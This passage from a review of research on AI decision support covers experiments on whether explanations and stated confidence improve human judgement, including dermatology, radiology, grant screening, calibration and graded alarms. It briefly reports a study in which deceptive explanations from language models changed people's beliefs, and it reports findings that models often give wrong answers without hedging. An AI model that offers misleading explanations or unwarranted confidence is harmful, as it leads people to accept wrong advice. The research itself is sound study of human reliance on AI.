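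Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tried to separate the effect of a narrative's content from the effect of simply having a narrative. They used forecasts of a household's weekly electricity consumption, with language models in place of human readers. Well-written narratives didn't improve accuracy on any of five tasks. When the models guessed how far off a forecast was, their accuracy was 41.7% with the SHAP values and performance figures alone and 39.2% with a narrative added. Filler text raised the models' confidence just as real narratives did, and when the inputs were abnormal, narratives seemed to make the models less likely to flag an unreliable forecast. Language models are a poor substitute for nurses, so these results are more a reason to run the test on people than evidence of how people would respond.

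An explanation can raise overall accuracy by helping people check the system's recommendations or, if the system is more accurate than they are, by persuading them to accept everything. Measuring overreliance is a better way to tell which is happening, because it should fall if the explanation helps people check and rise if it persuades them.

### Whether high-stakes users need explanations

Rudin would avoid the problem by not using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. An *interpretable* model is simple enough for people to follow, so it needs no separate explanation that might be unfaithful. Rudin argues that simple models are usually no less accurate when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as age or number of past crimes. For example, a model with three rules based on age and past crimes predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

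Simple models are also easier to run and repair. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain at least one error. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from understanding the results well enough to find faults in the data. A judge can also see what a simple model leaves out. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects many judges don't know this.

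*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. The rule is most convincing for lending and bail. It is harder to apply to X-rays, where Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains and that interpretability is much harder to define. An interpretable model removes doubts about whether an explanation matches how the model works, but it doesn't let users check whether the answer is right. For example, a judge who understands a model's three rules still can't tell from them whether a particular defendant will be arrested again.

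Ghassemi and colleagues criticize post hoc explanations in medicine. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, which draws on their work, says that clinicians may take such an explanation as the reason for one patient's prediction, but current methods can't reliably provide that reason. An account of how a model reached its output also doesn't show that anyone should accept it.

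Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) reply in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgments either, and people rely on them anyway. They also cite an experiment in which heat maps helped radiologists tell the AI's good advice from bad. The comparison with human experts is weaker than it looks, because a doctor can ask a colleague follow-up questions and usually knows the colleague's record. But the radiologists' results suggest that an imperfect explanation can be useful to someone skilled enough to examine the same image.

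Some bioethicists would accept an opaque tool without any explanation if careful trials had shown that it works. Doctors often use treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century, and lithium for mood disorders for decades, without knowing how either drug worked. Plausible explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, choosing a simpler but less accurate model leads to avoidable deaths, and regulators should approve each tool only for the specific task it has been shown to do well.

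The hardest case for defenders of opaque tools is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the score to decide who could go home would have put those patients in danger. Defenders fairly answer that the network was right about who survives under normal care, and that the mistake would lie in using it for a different question. But testing its accuracy on past patients would not have revealed this danger, since the predictions were correct, so someone had to examine how the network used asthma in its predictions.

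A developer or hospital committee can spend weeks examining a model before anyone relies on it, and Fok and Weld think explanations are better suited to this kind of work than to single decisions. A nurse with a few minutes at the bedside probably gains more from a proven alert that shows the readings behind it, which makes a slipped sensor easy to spot. A declined loan applicant may have a legal right to an explanation whether or not it improves anyone's decisions.

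## Experiments that compare advice with and without explanations

Researchers test whether explanations improve decisions by giving some people an AI system's recommendations alone and others the same recommendations with reasons. They compare the two groups' decisions when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Most recent experiments use narrative explanations. People who saw explanations often followed more of the advice, but there is little evidence that they got better at spotting errors in it. Radiologists in one experiment did become more accurate, though some of their gain probably came from better AI answers rather than the explanations.

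### Lay people judging photographs of moles

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people with no medical training to decide whether photographs of skin showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, with and without help from an AI that was right about 10 of them, close to its usual accuracy.

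The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four displays. The simplest showed only the AI's diagnosis and confidence. The others added a heat map, a set of similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. An image model made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, then wrote the explanation.

Without AI, people were right 69.7% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed with each display.

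| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Displays that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong, which suggests that the explanations made people defer to the AI without helping them judge its advice.

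Written explanations still produced the largest overall gain, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong:

(10/12 × 13.4) − (2/12 × 21.1) ≈ 7.7 points

Compared with the diagnosis alone, written explanations added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away 6.5 when it was wrong. If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, written explanations would do more harm than good when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. The extra loss from written explanations when the AI was wrong was statistically significant, but the differences between the four overall gains were not.

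Deferring to this AI was reasonable for most of these people. They were right 75.8% of the time with its help, while the AI alone was right 83.3% of the time, so the average person would have done better by copying all of the AI's answers.

But this measure gives equal weight to a missed cancer and a false alarm. Almost all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, with accuracy on harmless moles rising by about 11 points. Half of the photographs showed moles and half showed melanomas, so accuracy on melanomas can have risen by only about one point, which means the AI helped people find few additional cancers.

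The wrong explanations usually described features that were visible in the photograph. In one case the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma, and the explanation included "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, and a lay person could confirm it from the photograph. But some benign moles are also asymmetrical, and a lay person wouldn't know how much weight to give the asymmetry.

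Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right, people with written explanations did better than people with heat maps or similar photographs, most clearly when the explanations were poor. In an MIT News article about the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made the explanations sound confident, so more cautious wording might have done less harm.

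*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, puts the gain with written explanations at about 13% and the loss at about 21%, matching the earlier preprint.

### Physicians and skin disease

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. The physicians typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, rather than choosing between two answers. Working alone, they put the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time. With the AI's help, this rose by 21.5 percentage points.

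The physicians improved most with the diagnosis alone (25.8 points) and least with written explanations (17.7 points). The difference was not statistically significant, although Zewe's article reports that clinicians did best without an explanation. The confidence interval ran from 21 points worse with written explanations to 4 points better, so the experiment rules out a large benefit from written explanations but not a small one.

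When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist wrong advice because they can check an explanation against what they already know. The lay people instead used the explanation to form their initial opinion.

That conclusion is plausible, but accuracy is a poor way to test it here. Physicians who were right about one time in nine could not become much less accurate. If a physician switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong diagnosis, they followed bad advice but their score stayed the same. A better test would count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong answers.

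The physicians also often failed to put the AI's correct diagnosis first. The AI was right about 79% of the time, but with its help their first answers were right only about 33% of the time. The correct diagnosis was among their three answers about 60% of the time, so many of them seem to have listed the AI's suggestion below their own.

A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task provides better evidence that expertise matters. The students relied more on the AI than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. They were also more likely to be "deferential", Xu and colleagues' term for participants who got a photograph right only when the AI did too.

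This definition mixes deference with lack of knowledge. A student who ignores the AI but knows little dermatology will get few photographs right, and those will probably be among the roughly 80% that the AI got right. The same problem also weakens the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate than others before they saw any advice (65.8% versus 72.5%).

Written explanations did help physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. Among lay people, written explanations weakened this link when the AI was wrong.

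Specialists may gain a little from explanations designed for them. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) describes a system whose explanations closely matched dermatologists' own. Dermatologists who used it trusted the AI more and were more confident in their diagnoses than when they received ordinary AI advice.

A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), studied the decisions of 76 dermatologists. Their accuracy, averaged over patients with and without melanoma, was 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The same dermatologists worked with both versions, so practice may explain some of the gain.

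### Screening proposals for social ventures

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) studied the screening of grant proposals, a task with no clear right answer. In the experiment, 228 evaluators decided which of 48 proposals should pass the first round of a global health competition at MIT Solve, which funds ventures with social aims. In some cases they worked without AI, in others they saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, and in the rest they also saw the reasons for it.

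The team has written up this experiment several times, and its conclusions have become less favourable to explanations. The main findings of the 2024 draft were about how often evaluators followed the AI. Evaluators with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those without it.

When the AI recommended rejection on subjective grounds, which rely on personal judgment, evaluators followed it 12 points more often if it gave reasons. Adding reasons made no difference when the grounds were objective, meaning measurable facts.

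The draft also analyzed the evaluators' mouse clicks. When the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had seen its explanation. The researchers took this as a sign of closer scrutiny. But evaluators who already doubted the recommendation may have clicked more because they were looking for reasons to overrule it, so the result doesn't show that the explanation made anyone more careful.

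The next version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions and also assesses their quality. Evaluators with AI help made better decisions than those without it, but those who saw the AI's reasons did no better than those who saw only its recommendation. Lane and colleagues warned that the reasons might lead evaluators to reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

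*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes the latest paper as finding that "black-box recommendations improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". In the paper's 2025 version, both had improved decisions.

The latest paper also says that explanations suppress "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects the AI's advice. Evaluators who saw explanations were especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject a proposal, and they turned down more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced.

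*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the consultancy Okoone's article about the same paper, reports that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time whether or not they saw its reasons. Evaluators who never saw its recommendation agreed with it 54% of the time. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened without any advice, as in Spillner and colleagues' experiment on student dropouts.

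The two groups with AI help agreed with the AI's recommendations about equally often, but seeing reasons changed which recommendations people followed. Evaluators who saw reasons let through fewer weak proposals but rejected more good ones. These two effects could largely cancel out in an overall score.

These two mistakes have different consequences, because a weak proposal that passes the first round is reviewed again in the second, while a good one that fails is usually not reconsidered. An organisation screening for fraud might prefer the opposite balance, because a needless investigation may cost it less than a missed fraud.

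The measure of quality is also limited. The study counts a proposal as "good" if four experts would have advanced it, but nobody yet knows which ventures would have succeeded. The experts may share the evaluators' blind spots about unusual ideas. With only 48 proposals, a few on which the AI was badly wrong could also strongly affect the results.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The result most favorable to explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 US radiologists, who averaged almost 14 years of medical experience, and gave each 20 real cases with scans and a short description. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis for each case, for a total of 2,020 assessments.

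One group worked without AI. The other three received advice from GPT-4, one as a short answer, one as a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, and one as a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The short answer averaged 63 words and sometimes restated parts of the case, so it wasn't completely bare.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those with the short answer. The second comparison is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2 points. Neither the short answer nor the list significantly improved accuracy over no AI.

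Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed some of its answers, so its accuracy also differed between the formats. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 15 with the short answer. If radiologists followed the extra correct answer nine times out of ten, their average accuracy would rise by at most 4.5 points. The actual gain is probably smaller, because some of them would have solved that case anyway.

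Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still performed best. When they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, they found no significant benefit. Accuracy in these cases was 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 90% with the short answer and 96% with the list. They note that this second test excludes the cases where the AI's help could make the most difference.

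They think step-by-step reasoning worked because it helped radiologists recognise the AI's mistakes. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI, depending on which parts of its output were correct. For the list, it counts only the top diagnosis.

| What the AI got right | Short answer | List of five | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
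| Diagnosis only | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Explanation only | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Neither | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists accepted about 30% of the wrong diagnoses whether they saw step-by-step reasoning or only a short answer, so the reasoning doesn't seem to have helped them catch more errors. Surprisingly, its advantage over the short answer was largest when the diagnosis was correct but the explanation was flawed. The radiologists were probably judging the diagnosis against the scan and paying less attention to the reasons.

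Radiologists shown the list of five did much worse when its top diagnosis was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists may stop thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it. But the AI's top diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases with the list and only four with step-by-step reasoning, so the percentages for wrong advice come from different small sets of cases, some of which may have been harder.

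The radiologists rated the formats about equally helpful, so a satisfaction survey wouldn't have revealed the difference in accuracy. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, including the group that saw its step-by-step reasoning.

### Making explanations more persuasive

If explanations work partly by persuading people, more persuasive ones should have a larger effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people recruited online. Half judged from census data whether a person earned more than a certain amount, and the other half judged whether a student would pass a course.

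Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o. One group saw only the prediction, while the other three also saw an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to encourage people to read them. After each of the 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately. They found no significant difference in accuracy between the four groups. People with explanations followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, but the type of display accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

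A small rise in compliance can leave accuracy looking unchanged. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, and an explanation makes people 5 points more likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong. If there are two possible answers, following correct advice more often raises accuracy by 3.5 points, and following wrong advice more often lowers it by 1.5. The net gain is 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

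Additional analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations made people slower and worse at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. The researchers hadn't planned these analyses, so the result needs another test. The extremely persuasive explanations used exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put some readers off.

Feedback showed these participants the AI's mistakes throughout the session, much like the people in Dietvorst's experiments, but those with explanations still followed it more than those without. Twenty decisions may be too few to learn when an explanation is misleading.

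Bad explanations can also be convincing. In *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of true and false information on 589 people and found that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than accurate, honest ones. A language model's explanation of a wrong recommendation usually isn't meant to deceive, but it is still a fluent argument for a false conclusion.

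People can also understand a model better without making different decisions. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Martens and others that turned tables of SHAP values into written accounts. About 93% of general users found the accounts more convincing than the tables, and readers understood the model's reasoning much better. But the accounts didn't change how often readers agreed with the AI's decisions. A bank might reasonably use such accounts to teach loan officers how its model works, but that wouldn't guarantee better lending decisions.

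### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring overall accuracy, which rises when users defer to an AI that is more accurate than they are. The lay people judging moles gained from written explanations because their AI was right 83% of the time. If it had been right half the time, their accuracy would have fallen by about 4 points with written explanations and 3 with the diagnosis alone, assuming they responded to right and wrong advice as they did in the study.

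The AI's accuracy can also determine who benefits. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Groh and others in which primary care physicians were less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The gap shrank with help from an AI that was 84% accurate and grew with one that was 47% accurate.

Differences in accuracy can't explain everything, though. The physicians were right about 12% of the time on their own and their AI was right about 79% of the time, so deferring to it more would have made them much more accurate. Yet adding written explanations to the AI's diagnosis didn't improve their accuracy more than the diagnosis alone did. The explanations didn't persuade these physicians in the way they persuaded lay people.

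Expertise probably explains part of this, but it doesn't reliably protect people from accepting wrong advice. Experienced radiologists accepted about three in ten wrong diagnoses in two of the formats and most in the third. In the 2024 draft of the screening study, explanations affected experts and community volunteers similarly, but the experts were people connected with MIT Solve, such as staff and sponsors, who didn't necessarily know more than the volunteers about the health problem a proposal addressed.

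The effect of an explanation seems to depend on whether the user knows enough to check the particular reason given. A lay person and a dermatologist can both see that a mole is asymmetrical, but only the dermatologist knows how often harmless moles look like that. A physician who rarely sees a certain skin disease may be closer in this ability to the lay person than to the dermatologist.

This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can use them to verify the answer. The screening study offers some support within a single experiment, since reasons increased compliance on subjective criteria but not objective ones. Evaluators can look up a fact in the proposal, but they have nothing similar to consult when the AI rates an idea as unoriginal. In the experiment with census and student data, people couldn't check the prediction, and explanations made them follow both right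 and wrong advice more often.

The radiology results fit Fok and Weld's account less well. Radiologists rejected about as many wrong diagnoses with the short answer as with step-by-step reasoning, although the reasoning should have helped them because they had the scans and the training to read them. Perhaps they didn't need the reasons because they could already check a named diagnosis against the scan, which is what Fok and Weld expect an explanation to help people do.

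Workload is another possible cause, since a ready-made argument for rejecting a proposal saves a tired evaluator the effort of building one. According to a version of the screening study's abstract reposted by Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care (2025), evaluators relied more on AI because rapid screening takes high mental effort. This is plausible, because the students in Manzey and colleagues' chemical plant study also checked fewer alarms when they had a second task.

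But none of these experiments varied the workload while keeping the explanations the same. The people judging incomes and exam results worked on one short task, mostly for less than 20 minutes, and followed the AI's advice more when it came with explanations. So the effect doesn't require a heavy workload, though one may strengthen it. Researchers could test this by giving radiologists the same 20 cases and the same explanations, with half working at their own pace and half at the pace of a busy night shift.

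## Showing how sure the system is

A system can show how likely its recommendation is to be right without explaining it. Suppose a bank's system recommends declining two loan applicants, one with 95% confidence and the other with 55%. As long as those percentages are accurate, the loan officer can spend less time on the first applicant and more on the second without knowing how the model works.

### Checking whether stated confidence is accurate

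*Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a system gives 100 recommendations with 80% confidence in each and 65 are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

A single mistake says little about calibration, because a recommendation with 80% confidence should be wrong one time in five. Researchers therefore sort many past cases into bins by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, describe the usual summary, the *expected calibration error*. It averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more cases:

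Calibration error = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose the same system also gives 300 recommendations with 60% confidence, and 180 of them are right. Confidence matches accuracy in that bin, so the calibration error is 100/400 × 15 + 300/400 × 0, or 3.75 points. The average is low even though confidence is off by 15 points for the recommendations the officer is least likely to check. The formula also ignores the direction of each gap, so it can't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident.

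A calibrated system can still be useless. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the hospital stays at Tufts, so a system that gave every patient a 3.3% risk would have been perfectly calibrated but wouldn't have helped anyone decide whom to examine.

A system can also rank patients well without being calibrated. If Epic halved every score its sepsis model produced, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same. So a risk score from 0 to 100 isn't necessarily a probability. At Tufts, a score of 25 or more set off an alert, but only 14.5% of alerts were true. If the scores had been probabilities, at least 25% of alerts would have been true.

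Developers can turn scores into probabilities by *recalibrating* them on past cases with known outcomes. The simplest method groups scores into bins. If 12% of past patients with scores between 40 and 50 developed sepsis, the screen shows 12% for the next patient in that range. *Platt scaling* fits a smooth S-shaped curve. *Isotonic regression* allows a curve of any shape as long as a higher score never gets a lower probability, but with few cases the curve can fit chance variation.

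Nizri and colleagues used isotonic regression to recalibrate two neural networks. The calibration error fell from 8.9 points to 0.8 for a network that predicted rain in Australia, and from 6.4 points to 0.6 for one that predicted whether borrowers would repay. The share of correct predictions barely changed, because recalibration changes the scores without adding any information about the weather or the borrower.

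### Alarms with more than one level

An alert can show how sure the system is, for example with a yellow light for a possible problem and a red one for a probable problem. Researchers call this a *likelihood alarm* or graded alarm. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested the idea on people who had to track a target while watching four numbers for signs of a signal. They found that showing how likely a signal was could help people divide their attention between the two tasks, without necessarily adding to their mental load.

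The 4,480 alerts at Tufts, of which 650 were true, can show what a hospital might gain. Suppose the software could split them into two levels (the split is invented):

| Level | Alerts | True | False | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| Low | 3,980 | 400 | 3,580 | 10% |
| All | 4,480 | 650 | 3,830 | 14.5% |

A team with time for only 500 alerts would find 250 patients with sepsis by taking the high-level ones, compared with about 73 if it picked alerts at random. At the stricter cost-benefit cutoff of 16.7%, the Tufts alerts as a whole don't justify a response, but the 500 high-level ones would.

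Staff may treat a low-level alert as an all-clear. The low level contains 400 of the 650 true alerts, and the model produces no alert for another 399 patients with sepsis. If staff ignored every low-level alert, 799 of the 1,049 patients with sepsis would go without a timely response. A hospital could reduce this risk by setting a different response for each level, such as an immediate visit for a high-level alert and a check on the next round for a low-level one.

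People respond differently to each alert level. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk gave 44 students the chemical plant simulation that Manzey and colleagues had used. The students couldn't check the alerts, and a missed fault carried the same penalty as a needless repair. The systems had one, two or three alert levels, but each gave 68 alerts per 100 containers, of which about 29 were true.

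| Alert levels | Responses (share of alerts true) | True alerts answered | Needless repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 38 of 68 (43%) | about 16 | about 22 |
| Two | Red: 16 of 16 (88%); yellow: 12 of 52 (29%) | about 18 | about 10 |
| Three | Red: 16 of 16 (88%); amber: 12 of 18 (50%); yellow: 1 of 34 (18%) | about 20 | about 9 |

The last two columns are estimates that assume students couldn't tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour. The graded systems led to fewer wrong decisions, mainly because students made fewer needless repairs. The researchers found no significant drop in missed faults. The cry-wolf effect had moved to the yellow alerts, where ignoring an alert was more often right.

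Students whose alarm had three levels ignored almost all the yellow alerts, as if the light had been green. A hospital might therefore get the same benefit from an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold. *Do we really need more stages?* tested this with 60 students and found that they missed the fewest faults with such an alarm, 69% of whose alerts were true. The alarm itself missed more faults than the other systems, but students responded to so many of its alerts that fewer faults were missed overall.

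That result is a good reason to consider a higher threshold before adding colours. But it came from a task where nobody could verify an alert, and raising the threshold on a sepsis model removes true alerts that a bedside nurse might have recognised.

Extra levels don't always help. Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from adding an intermediate level to alerts about aircraft conflicts in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had 18 students search X-ray images of bags for weapons. An automated aid labelled each bag "danger" or "safe", or used two further labels, "warning" and "possible safe", when it was less sure.

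When the aid was right 90% of the time, students did worse with four labels than with two, and worse than the aid would have done alone. Perhaps the weaker labels encouraged them to second-guess the aid. At 70% and 80% accuracy, the number of labels made no significant difference. Only six students worked at each level of accuracy, so the finding needs to be tested with more people.

### Better-matched trust without better decisions

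A percentage gives people finer information than a coloured light, but it may not improve their decisions. In the best-known early test, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After making a prediction, participants could keep it or use the AI's. Half saw how often the AI was right on similar people, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10".

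People who saw the AI's confidence used its predictions more often when that confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see it used them about equally often at every confidence level. Showing the AI's confidence therefore helped people match their trust more closely to its accuracy on each case.

However, participants' final predictions were no more accurate. On their own, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI, which was more accurate at every confidence level. When the AI was unsure, participants found the case hard too, so rejecting its prediction didn't help. They usually already agreed with the predictions it was very sure about.

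A well-calibrated confidence score can lead to better or worse decisions, depending on what the user knows beyond the system's data. Suppose a bank's system shows 55% confidence in its recommendation on each of 100 borderline loan applications, and 55 of the recommendations are right. A loan officer who would get 52 right alone loses three correct decisions by rejecting the system's advice, while an officer who knows the local employers well and would get 70 right gains 15 by rejecting it.

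People may also pay little attention to a system's stated confidence. It made no significant difference to compliance in Pharmer and colleagues' ship-steering experiment. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with AI, found that the AI's confidence weakly predicted whether people switched to its answer, and that the quality of its explanation changed how much the confidence mattered.

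Nizri and colleagues tested whether better calibration changes what people do. They asked 150 people to say how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity after seeing a rain forecast, and had 175 play loan officers who saw the predicted chance of repayment. Recalibrating the predictions did not change how much people trusted them or how closely people's decisions followed them. The average correction was less than nine points, and each person saw only 20 cases, so many probably never noticed the difference.

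The researchers then changed the displayed numbers to allow for how people perceive probabilities. *Prospect theory*, developed by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, holds that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. A common formula for the weight people give to a probability *p* is:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Nizri and colleagues used a γ of 0.71, taken from a survey of Americans. At that value, people treat a stated 90% chance as about 79% and a stated 10% chance as about 17%. The screen might therefore show 90% to make people act as if the chance were 80%.

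People's decisions followed these adjusted numbers more closely than the calibrated ones, but the study did not measure whether the decisions were better. The adjustment also makes the displayed numbers false. Staff who keep records would find that recommendations marked 90% were right only about 80% of the time, and might reasonably stop trusting the numbers.

Nizri and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and others in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI overstated its confidence. When a system is more accurate than its users, anything that makes them follow it more can improve their accuracy, as written explanations did for lay people judging moles.

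### Learning to correct a misleading score

Users might learn from experience how far to trust a badly calibrated score. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people. On each of 50 trials, participants briefly saw moving dots in different colours, then an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and how confident it was in that claim. They judged whether the AI was right and were immediately told the answer. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could do well only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

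| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for confidence scores that were too high or too low, and eventually did as well as people who saw standard scores. Reversed scores were much harder to correct for, and 44% of the people who saw them never learned to use them well.

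A loan officer would find it far harder to correct the AI's confidence score mentally. In the experiment, the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so clearly that a perfect judge could have scored 97%, and feedback was immediate. A loan officer's feedback is slow and incomplete, so the bank should correct the score before showing it to staff rather than expect them to adjust it in their heads.

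A bank could also show staff the system's record so far. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), had people run an imaginary bread shop while an algorithm advised them how much to order. Those who saw the algorithm's total profit next to their own trusted it more. They followed 48% of its recommendations and the others followed 45%, a difference that could easily be chance.

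### How people read "I'm not sure"

Language models often express uncertainty in words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a synthesis of 20 studies of 52 such expressions, found that people broadly agree on what most of them mean, with "possible" the main exception. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how language models express doubt, reports that people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common or severe. A nurse may therefore think that "possible sepsis" is more likely than "possible rash" even if the two are equally common.

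*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell from a model's wording whether its answer is right. Across the experiments, 301 people read answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Users don't normally see these probabilities.

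The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, these readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

The researchers then had the models begin their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in an answer when the wording was more certain, as they should be. But longer explanations also made people more confident, without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

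Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching a model's wording to its internal confidence by analyzing only the responses in which the two happened to match. For these responses, people estimated much more accurately how likely the model was to be right. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were still no more accurate, because most of them knew too little about the subjects to improve on a doubtful answer. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

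In practice the wording often doesn't match. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each question had a complete version and one that lacked a key detail. For example, the complete version of one question was about which tribe Geronimo led, and the incomplete version was only "Of which tribe was this chief?"

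When a question was incomplete, the models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer about a third of the time. Their error rate rose from 39% on the complete questions to 52% on the incomplete ones. Three quarters of all the wrong answers contained no hedge, and the share was about the same for complete and incomplete questions. Hedges were somewhat informative, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40% of the others. The researchers had told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging.

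Adding more hedges wouldn't necessarily help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept an AI's answers, but no more accurate. Hedges can therefore make people doubt an AI's answers in general without helping them tell which ones are right.

### How often leading models guess

A model that doesn't know an answer can also decline to give one, which is easier for users to interpret than a hedge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models do this, using 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines.

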